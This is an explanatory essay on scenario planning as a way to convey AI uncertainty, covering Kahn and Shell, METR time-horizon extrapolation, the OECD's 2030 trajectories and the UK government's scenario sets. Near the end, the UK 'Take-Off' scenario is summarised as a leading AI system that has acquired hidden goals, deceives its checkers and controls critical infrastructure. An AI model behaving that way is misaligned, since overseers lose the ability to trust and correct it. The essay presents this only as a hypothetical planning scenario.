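# Scenario planning as a way to explain AI research and show what is uncertain about AI's future

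## What scenario planning is and why it is applied to AI

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write several plausible accounts of how events might go and ask what they would do in each. Military strategists in the United States started it in the 1950s, and Shell made it famous in the 1970s. Governments, think tanks and forecasters now apply it to artificial intelligence to explain what technical findings could lead to and to show how much the possible outcomes differ.

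Spaniol and Rowland's *Defining scenario* (2018) compared more than 400 full and partial definitions and found that they share a vocabulary, although scholars have complained for decades that the term has no agreed meaning. In the definition that emerges, a scenario concerns the future and forces outside the planner's control. It is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or narrative description, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on the "intuitive logics" school, which grew out of Shell's practice, so some of the agreement may come from their choice of sources. The requirement that a scenario belong to a set also fits AI badly, because writers on AI have published single scenarios too. It is simpler to use "scenario" for one account and "scenario set" for several.

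Take the question whether AI systems will do most of the work of software engineers by the end of 2030. It allows four kinds of answer, all with invented content in this table:

| Form | What it is | An answer in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A statement of what someone expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date | There is a 40% chance that AI systems will do most of this work by 31 December 2030. |
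| Scenario | A coherent description of one way the future could unfold, with its assumptions | AI systems write nearly all code by 2030, but companies keep their engineers, because somebody has to decide what to build and answer for the errors. This assumes steady technical progress and unchanged liability law. |
| Scenario set | Several contrasting scenarios that appear together, to show a range | The scenario above, beside one in which progress stalls in 2027 for want of electricity and one in which AI systems run whole projects and most engineers change trade. |
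| Storyline | One scenario told in detail, period by period | In 2027 a large bank lets AI systems change its code overnight. In 2028 a faulty change stops its payments for two days. In 2029 regulators demand a named engineer behind every change. |

Scenarios are harder to evaluate than forecasts, which anyone can score once their dates have passed, at least over a long run. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) follow the usual rule that a scenario is plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely. They add that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure rather than be variations on one base case.

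### Kahn at RAND and Wack at Shell

Herman Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some much better than others. The word "scenario" came from the theatre by way of Hollywood. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland cite, the humorist Leo Rosten proposed it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasized the story more than forecasting. By 1962, Kahn had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*.

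The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as an attempt to describe in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. According to the text, writing a scenario forces the writer to deal with details that people can skip in an abstract discussion, and to consider how politics, economics and personalities affect each other. Scenarios can also substitute for case histories when real cases are scarce, as they were for nuclear war and are for very capable AI. The text says that scenarios are not predictive devices and advises against keeping to the most probable events: "History is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible."

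Pierre Wack, an economist, brought the technique into business. From 1971 to 1981, he directed the Royal Dutch/Shell planning group that studied the business environment. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes how the method developed. He argued that forecasts are right most of the time because the world usually stays much the same, but that they fail when managers need them most, when a large shift makes whole strategies obsolete.

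Shell's first scenarios did not help either. In France, Wack's colleagues combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market, and got four futures that led to no decision. A later worldwide set was properly quantified and internally consistent, but top managers still could not use it. Wack then separated what was already settled from what remained open. For example, if heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the cities downstream within days. His team looked for similarly predictable developments in the oil market. They went through the exporting countries one by one and found none that had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend more oil revenue. The exporters with the most oil had little reason to sell it faster, so a squeeze on supply looked close to inevitable.

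In September 1972 Shell's planners presented this to top management in two families of scenarios. One family described a supply disruption in 1975. The other assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, to show managers what they had to believe to go on as before. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge discoveries in every oil province at once, producing countries willing to deplete their fields for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. The presentations went well, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them.

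This disappointment led Wack to his central claim, that scenarios work only when they change what decision-makers assume about the world. He called a manager's mental model of the business a microcosm and wrote that "unless the corporate microcosm changes, managerial behavior will not change". So for 1973 his team aimed its message at what each group of managers feared, telling the exploration side that it was about to lose most of its concessions and the refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. The oil embargo began that October.

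Wack was judging his own work, without a comparison company, and he admitted that the embargo convinced the managers whom the scenarios had not. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision is mixed. Shell's scenarios also included a forecast, since by 1973 the team regarded a steep rise in oil prices as certain and left open only its timing, its size and how others would react. They could do that because they knew the oil business thoroughly. Ted Newland, Wack's principal associate, later told Millett that he did not see how the method could work for other kinds of company, which raises doubt about using it for AI.

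Millett also points out that Wack changed the meaning of "scenario" from a path starting in the present, as Kahn had used it, to an alternative future state, whatever steps led there. Both meanings still appear in work on AI. A storyline is close to Kahn's meaning, and many scenario sets are closer to Wack's.

### Exploring, predicting and recommending

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking. The AI literature has examples of each. *AI 2027* is predictive, since it was offered as a best guess. The scenario sets from the UK Government Office for Science are explorative, and *AI 2040* is normative, since it recommends a course of action.

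Scenarios that recommend a course of action start from a future and work backwards. In the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, the planner chooses a future to reach or avoid and then asks what events could lead there. The planner does this even if the goal is as remote as world government, because comparing it with the present focuses attention. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, treat this "backcasting" as a variant of scenario planning and caution that knowing what needs to be done is separate from being able to do it, which often depends on wider acceptance. Readers need to know which type of scenario they are reading, because those who mistake a recommendation for a prediction will think its writers naive, and those who expect a prediction from a set of exploratory scenarios will think the writers could not make up their minds.

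### Terms for AI progress

Most AI scenarios use a few technical terms, of which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most loosely defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The report cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Expectations have moved since then, but the 69-year gap between answers to two similar-sounding questions is a reason to check definitions before comparing forecasts.

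A benchmark is a standard set of test problems for scoring AI systems. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a system. Outsiders can observe inputs such as compute more easily than ability, though the same amount of compute does not always produce the same ability.

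An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, put the time horizon of the model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours for a 50% success rate. If the horizon is H today and doubles every T months, it will be H × 2^(t/T) after t months, provided the trend holds. A horizon that starts at five hours and doubles every four months reaches 320 hours, or eight working weeks, after two years. If it doubles every eight months, it reaches 40 hours, or one working week. Two analysts who agree on every measurement to date can therefore write quite different scenarios solely because they expect different doubling times.

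### Deep uncertainty and the case for scenarios

An insurer cannot say which house will burn down next year, but it can set a price using records of thousands of fires. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the right model or even the list of possible outcomes. AI arguably meets all three conditions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They disagree as much about how the world works as about the numbers, including whether larger versions of current systems will be enough, how quickly the economy will absorb them, and how much AI will speed up AI research. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, adds that forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, but that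 many questions about catastrophic AI risk have no clear class of similar cases.

Some things about AI are much less uncertain than this. Sarma and colleagues find that trends in compute, capital investment and the regular improvement of performance with scale have predictive value. A data centre already under construction is like the rain on the upper Ganges in Wack's example, because it lets forecasters anticipate some of what will follow.

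Convergence Analysis argues for scenario planning by pointing to the failures of forecasting. AI experts disagree widely, and their survey answers change with the phrasing of the question. Experienced forecasters, meanwhile, often lack knowledge of AI. In one analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the forecasting platform Metaculus did only slightly better than chance, although it did better in another analysis that covered a different set of AI questions.

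The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to combine subject expertise with forecasting skill. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on shorter-range questions, and gave them incentives to persuade each other. They exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts over several months. The specialists began with much higher estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction than the superforecasters did, and neither group had moved far towards the other by the end, a result the organisers called puzzling.

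Convergence Analysis concludes that planners should test each strategy against several possible futures instead of relying on one prediction. Its example is the AI developer Anthropic, which set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how difficult it is to make AI safe. Anthropic works on both safety techniques and ways of measuring how safe a system is. If making AI safe is easy, the measurements will confirm that the techniques work. If it is impossible, the failure of the techniques will serve as a warning, and the measurements will convince other people of the problem. The research programme makes sense in every case, so nobody has to agree first on how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

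The tournament gives this argument less support than it needs. When two groups fail to converge, either at least one of them is wrong or the evidence is too thin to force agreement, but that doesn't make their estimates worthless. Suppose one group puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and the other at 10%, and a precaution that would prevent it costs a thousandth of the damage. The precaution is worth its cost on either estimate, but people can see this only if the estimates are written down. The disagreement also concerned distant and unprecedented events. Metaculus forecasts have been well calibrated on questions that have since resolved, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, although Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to the long range.

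Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Millett, who worked on more than 100 scenario projects, found that teams and executives drift towards the scenarios they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. He found that assigning probabilities made them consider likely futures they would have preferred to ignore and explain their reasoning. Millett was a consultant describing a method he sold, so his account is no better as evidence than Wack's. But Convergence Analysis concedes that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to decide which scenarios are likelier. It argues that scenarios complement forecasts, partly by showing which questions are worth forecasting. That position is compatible with the need to judge likelihood, but the stronger claim that deep uncertainty makes probabilities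 pointless is not.

### Two jobs that can pull apart

People who write scenarios about AI have two aims, and one is to put technical findings in terms that non-specialists can understand. A time horizon of 320 hours means little to a minister, but she can question an account of a department that hands a two-month software project to an AI system and gets it back finished. Townend and colleagues argue that a technical synthesis is enough for specialists, but that reaching a wider audience requires a broader narrative.

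The other job is to make uncertainty visible, and a good story makes that harder. Townend and colleagues ask anyone who presents conclusions about the future to separate known facts from what is probable, what rests on judgement and what is speculation. A story presents all four with the same confidence. The two-month project assumes the faster of the two doubling times above. Under the slower one, the finished job would be a week's work, but the minister couldn't learn that from the scene. Kahn's Hudson Institute had already acknowledged that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do little or nothing for the rest.

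A set of scenarios can show more of the uncertainty than a single one, but describing each in detail takes a lot of work. Wack found that writing four scenarios as fully as one ordinary Shell plan would almost quadruple the work, and he later judged that the six he showed management in 1972 were far too many. Writers with limited resources and readers with limited patience have to choose between one scenario detailed enough to picture and several with only enough detail to compare.

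## Turning measurements of AI capability into descriptions

A scene in which a government department hands a two-month software project to an AI system can be developed from test results in four steps. Someone measures what current systems can do, extends the trend under one or more assumptions, reads off the level at some date, and describes what systems at that level do. In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 that follow all of these steps. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) includes an annex with enough of the arithmetic for anyone to redo it.

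### From test results to a time horizon

METR derives time horizons from a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that both people and AI systems have attempted. For each system it fits a curve that relates success to task length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(h / t)

Here p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For OpenAI's model GPT-5, Hobbs and colleagues start from horizons of 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. (Their text gives the 50% figure as 217 minutes, probably a slip, since their table has 137, which is 2 hours and 17 minutes, and their projections fit 137.) These horizons give a β of about 0.83. If the same curve held at 99% success, GPT-5's horizon would be about half a minute. The curve is unreliable that far out, because a few faulty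 test tasks could ruin a 99% estimate, but it gives an idea of the gap between being able to do a task and being reliable enough to do it without supervision.

The human times are also estimates, but METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The source is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether stronger testers had worked on the harder tasks, which could alter the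 doubling time as well.

The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different amounts of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Hobbs and colleagues report that the 80% horizon rose from 2 minutes for the older model GPT-4o to 26 minutes for GPT-5. Nearly all of that growth falls in the range where Fithian found little rise in difficulty, so it probably took less improvement than a thirteenfold increase suggests.

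METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. In its January release, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger set as "nearly saturated". Some models never get a score, because METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, can omit releases for lack of staff time. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say at the end of the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anyone who extends the trend to 2030 therefore starts from the part of the scale with the fewest tasks.

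### Four rules for extending the trend

Hobbs and colleagues start from a doubling time of seven months for software tasks and adjust it differently for each of their four classes of scenario.

| Class | Rule | 50% horizon, mid-2030 | 80% horizon, mid-2030 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once more and then stays put | 4 hours | about 50 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 2 days | about 11 hours |
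| Progress continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days | about 110 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | over a month | over a month |

The 50% values are theirs. They also plotted the four classes at 80% success. The last column is a reconstruction of those 80% values, made by applying their rules to the 26-minute starting point over 56 months, the period that reproduces their 50% values.

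A "day" in these figures is 24 hours. Hobbs and colleagues cap every projection at one calendar month, which they count as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. The measure is based on how long people spend working on a task, so 24 days means 576 hours of work, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks. A minister who reads this as 24 eight-hour working days will underestimate the task by a factor of three.

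The two bent curves behave very differently from an ordinary exponential. When progress slows, the doublings take 7, 9.1 and 11.8 months and so on, so fewer than five fit into 56 months. When it accelerates, they take 7, 6.3 and 5.7 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to only 70 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite on paper. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% reduction from each doubling to the next "relatively arbitrary". They would expect the accelerated scenario in 2027 with 30% instead, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with no acceleration. Those dates fit a threshold roughly twenty doublings above the 2025 level, a factor of about a million. The date of the most dramatic class therefore depends on a part of the curve far beyond one month, the point at which they assume that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator.

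They describe the extrapolation as one input among many, alongside the research literature and interviews with nine technical experts, and they attach no probabilities to the classes.

### The same start with three doubling times

A worked example shows how much depends on the rule. It starts from an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, METR's leading figure in May 2026. The 80% level is safer here because three-hour tasks are still well within the range of the tests. December 2030 is 55 months later, so the horizon by then is 3.1 × 2^(55/T) hours, where T is the doubling time in months. The table counts a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000.

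| Doubling time | 80% horizon in December 2030 | Horizon reaches one working month | What a briefing might promise for the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 74 hours | early 2032 | An AI system can take over a job that would keep an engineer busy for almost two weeks. |
| 7 months | 720 hours | autumn 2029 | An AI system can take over a project that would occupy an engineer for about four months. |
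| 4 months | 43,000 hours | spring 2028 | An AI system can do alone what would take an engineer some 21 years. |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 575. Errors in the starting value matter far less. If the true horizon in May 2026 were smaller by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, every milestone in the middle row would come about eight months later.

Choosing a doubling time requires a judgement about what causes the growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January release, horizons doubled about every 7.6 months before 2024 (threefold growth a year) and have doubled about every 3.6 months since (tenfold). The post attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of all computing power. Hobbs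 and colleagues give the same reason. Computing power for reinforcement learning had been growing tenfold a year and, on current estimates, would reach the total supply of training compute during 2026. That supply grows only about fourfold a year.

If they are right, a four-month doubling time until 2030 would require something new to speed up progress, such as AI systems that do much of AI research. A twelve-month doubling time would require an obstacle that has not appeared in the estimates, because Hobbs and colleagues find that developers could keep scaling up at the present rate until about 2030, when electricity is likely to become the limit. Neither can be ruled out, but the middle row depends on the fewest unexpected developments.

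Ordinary prose can hide these differences. The sentence "By 2030, AI systems complete substantial software projects on their own" is true in every row of the table. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) tells British policymakers that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Readers have to work out for themselves that the horizon doubled roughly every three months, much faster than the seven-month doubling in the OECD paper. News reports can also get the numbers wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but it was seven.

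### From a level to a description

A minister still cannot tell from a time horizon of 110 hours what an AI system would be like to work with, so Hobbs and colleagues use the OECD's capability indicators to describe this. The indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers performance that matches all aspects of the human ability.

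The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, which 25 researchers reviewed in late 2024. AI's rating for each ability is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The ratings draw on good tests where these exist, as for language and vision. Few exist for social interaction and creativity, so experts used their own judgement.

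| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030: slows | 2030: continues | 2030: accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
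| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No formula converts the time horizons into these scores. Hobbs and colleagues call the scores hypothetical, and the seven kinds of task they extrapolated do not match the nine abilities. The scores also start from ratings the OECD completed in November 2024, whereas the software trend starts from an August 2025 model, so the ratings leave out most of a year in which AI reasoning improved quickly.

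The written descriptions are more useful to non-specialists than the scores, mainly because they show what is left for people to do. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly complete many tasks that would take a person a few hours, but people still have to supply detailed instructions and background and check the results. If progress slows, the systems become assistants that handle well-defined computer jobs lasting hours or days, while people define the jobs and review the important decisions. If progress continues, people set the direction and limits, and the systems carry out month-long professional projects in digital settings. If progress accelerates, the systems pursue broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. A permanent secretary could use these descriptions to examine who currently reviews work in her department.

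Each class also has a historical parallel. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, and researchers discovered antibiotics more slowly once they had found the easy ones. Computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially. These parallels make the classes easy to remember and show that each pattern has occurred in some technology, but they aren't evidence of which one AI will follow.

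The four main classes assume that abilities keep advancing at roughly their present relative rates. To loosen this assumption, Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants, two for each class:

- **Stalls:** AI as a narrow tool gains a level in problem solving, mainly in areas such as coding and mathematics. Simple AI agents gain one in metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct their own reasoning.
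- **Slows:** Simple robots gain a level in both physical abilities. Socially limited AI stays at level 2 in social interaction.
- **Continues:** Forgetful AI loses a level in memory, problem solving and social interaction, because it cannot retain what it learns on the job. Digital-only AI loses one in vision and both physical abilities.
- **Accelerates:** In the artificial general intelligence variant, every ability reaches level 5. In the superintelligence variant, the seven non-physical abilities go beyond it.

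These variants are more useful for policy than their brief descriptions suggest. A social care ministry planning for "progress continues" would expect some robots to work in changing, real-world settings. Under digital-only AI, it would expect excellent help with paperwork but hardly any with lifting patients. Forgetful AI would do well at a self-contained project but badly as a case worker who has to remember a family from one month to the next.

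The OECD set has also informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of AI capabilities and risks for governments. The OECD says the paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the report's safety assessment. A review of risks needs some view of how capable AI systems may become, and the four classes offer a range instead of a single forecast. People involved in the report also contributed to the paper. Hobbs and colleagues thank members of the report's writing team for their input, and the nine experts they interviewed included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report. If both documents describe the same range of futures, that agreement therefore does not come from two independent assessments.

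### What gets lost on the way

Software has the best data, so software tasks end up being used to represent work in general. Hobbs and colleagues ran their extrapolation for seven kinds of task, and the results for the other six were quite different, so any single figure for "AI in 2030" leaves out most of the variation. In 2025 the 50% horizon was under two minutes for operating a computer and 741 minutes for answering doctoral-level science questions. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 months for the science questions to 20 months for driving. If each trend continues, AI systems in mid-2030 will complete computer-use tasks longer than a month but drive for only about a day before a human has to intervene.

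The choice of tasks probably also makes AI look more capable than it is, because problems with checkable answers are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to score. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

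Some figures from real work also suggest that AI does worse there than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. The British report's figure for METR's tests, from eight months earlier, was a task length of 12 hours at 50% success. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real research, and that the gap is widening.

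His claim about the level is well supported, but the growth is less clear. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so by October they were doing better on tasks twice as long. That implies a doubling time of less than seven months at these low success rates, although Naam finds much slower growth at an 80% success rate. OpenAI is also assessing its own products, and its researchers may give the agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the measured success rate down.

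Descriptions of AI capability tend to leave out the success rate given in the annex. In the "progress continues" class, Hobbs and colleagues write that AI systems complete tasks of roughly a month "with high reliability". The trend behind that class gives a task length of 24 days at 50% success, and about 110 hours, or less than three working weeks, at 80%. Most managers would not call even 80% reliable. If a department runs five jobs in a row at that rate, each depending on the last, it will complete all five only about a third of the time, assuming the failures are independent. The trend therefore doesn't justify the phrase "high reliability", though other evidence may.

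A single score for problem solving would average out large differences between tasks, even within AI research. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. Whole-number levels also hide improvement. In the scenario where progress slows, five of the nine abilities improve by less than one level between 2024 and 2030, so their scores stay the same. Levels from different sets of scenarios also aren't equivalent. Level 1 on the OECD scales covers problems that AI has already solved. The British set ranks possible outcomes for 2030 against one another, and gives a capability score of 1 to systems that write nearly all code.

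The Government Office for Science is more careful than most about what it infers from METR's time horizon. It calls METR's data a useful signal of rapid progress in structured areas with checkable results, such as software engineering, but says the data do not directly measure performance on messier mental work. It also says its high-capability scenarios are "not a simple extrapolation from any single benchmark". Supplementing benchmarks with expert judgement protects the scenarios from a flaw in one test, but makes them harder to check because outsiders cannot redo that judgement.

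It also warns that a time horizon does not determine how fast people adopt AI. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable systems will be used more, because reliability builds trust, but it accepts that adoption of highly capable systems could stay low if access is restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. For example, an AI system that could finish a four-month engineering project in 2030 would not displace anyone if the law still required an engineer to do it. Hobbs and colleagues also allow for the opposite case, in which progress stalls but companies keep finding uses for the systems they have. Once employers have learned how to use it, a system no better than those of 2025 could put many people out of work.

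## Choosing the uncertainties and selecting a set of scenarios

AI's effect on a country will depend on how capable the best systems become, who can use them, how safe they are, what they do to jobs, and how the states that build them get on with each other. With n uncertainties and k possible outcomes for each, there are kⁿ combinations, so these five with two outcomes each give 32. That is more scenarios than a minister is likely to read, so somebody has to choose the few worth writing.

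### Five uncertainties and 32 combinations

The first British set of scenarios, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), dates from 2023. Officials wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit that November, with help from more than 70 experts. They listed 27 uncertainties from reading and workshops, such as whether AI would improve itself and whether countries would keep relying on global supply chains. They then grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and global cooperation.

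Like Wack, they treated some developments as settled. In every scenario, the leading models keep improving for a few years, a handful of companies stay at or near the front, and AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation.

The officials then drew an axis for each critical uncertainty, running between two plausible extremes in 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight. At the high end, it sets its own goals, improves itself and acts in the physical world without human input. The Government Office for Science calls this "an unrealistically binary simplification", but needed it to reduce the scenarios to a manageable number before adding the detail back.

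The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing all 32 combinations of outcomes on the axes and removing those that contradict themselves. Judging whole combinations one at a time is hard, so the team checked outcomes in pairs. The five axes have two extreme outcomes each, which form 40 pairs across different axes. If two outcomes cannot occur together, all eight combinations that contain both can be removed. These checks left 13 combinations. Experts then voted, which helped the team choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

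| 2023 scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Very capable open-source models do serious harm through misuse and accidents | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' specialised systems automate jobs, and the public turns against them | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | So many different systems are in circulation, some made for crime, that the authorities struggle | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
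| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A system that may be too general to evaluate fully spreads through the economy | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than expected, and investors look for something else | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The checks removed futures that were impossible or barely possible, while the experts voted for the ones they thought worth reading about. Interest was one of the stated criteria for the vote, which is a reason for some caution, because Millett observed that planning teams drift towards the scenarios they find interesting.

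None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, a gap that is visible only when the scenarios are compared. The Government Office for Science concludes from the set that stronger international collaboration is likely to be part of any favourable future, but none of the scenarios describes a world that has it.

### A consistency check by hand

An invented example with three axes shows how the elimination works. The first axis is whether, by 2030, anyone can download the best AI systems or those systems run only on their developers' computers. The second is whether one company supplies nearly all customers or many companies compete. The third is whether governments can withdraw a dangerous system everywhere within a day.

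| Who can run the best systems | Suppliers | Worldwide withdrawal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | One | Possible | Strike out | Nobody can recall copies from private computers, and rivals can sell the same system. |
| Anyone | One | Impossible | Strike out | Rivals can sell the same system, so one company cannot hold nearly all customers. |
| Anyone | Many | Possible | Strike out | Nobody can recall copies from private computers. |
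| Anyone | Many | Impossible | Keep | The three outcomes fit together. |
| Developers | One | Possible | Keep | One company can switch off its own machines. |
| Developers | One | Impossible | Keep | The company's home government may refuse to act. |
| Developers | Many | Possible | Keep | This would take a treaty, but a treaty is possible. |
| Developers | Many | Impossible | Keep | Some governments may protect their own companies. |

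Two forbidden pairs of outcomes eliminate three of the eight combinations, leaving five. Each pair eliminates two, and one combination contains both pairs.

Free copies and a worldwide recall contradict each other almost by definition, but free copies and a single dominant seller are only unlikely to occur together. A company that owned most of the world's data centres might keep its customers even if they could get copies for free. The Government Office for Science removed both incoherent and particularly implausible combinations. Removing the implausible ones is riskier, because surprises tend to look implausible beforehand, and planners write scenarios partly to prepare for surprises.

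### Six uncertainties and 15,625 combinations

When the Government Office for Science updated the set of scenarios in 2026, it reviewed the five uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions. The most important change suggested by peer reviewers was to separate job losses from adoption, since how widely firms use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. That made six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

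Checking every pair would now involve 375 pairs of scores. The Government Office for Science says it used the same method as before, but it reports no shortlist or vote for 2026. In practice, it rewrote the old scenarios with new evidence, and four of the five new scenarios have a named predecessor.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
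| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.)

A 5 is good for security and cooperation, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. Column totals also aren't a useful way to compare scenarios, because very different scenarios can have the same total. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both total 18. In the first, AI systems generally do what their operators want, and the problems are economic. In the second, the leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, deceives the people who check it and controls critical infrastructure.

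Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most instructive pair because they have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does and complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or more.

In Augmented Growth, several American companies develop the leading systems (access 3). The systems behave as intended, and defensive AI stops most large attacks (security 5). About half of businesses have adopted AI (adoption 4). Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment stays stable (displacement 2). Allied countries share safety standards, but rivalry continues and compliance elsewhere is only partial (cooperation 5, the top score).

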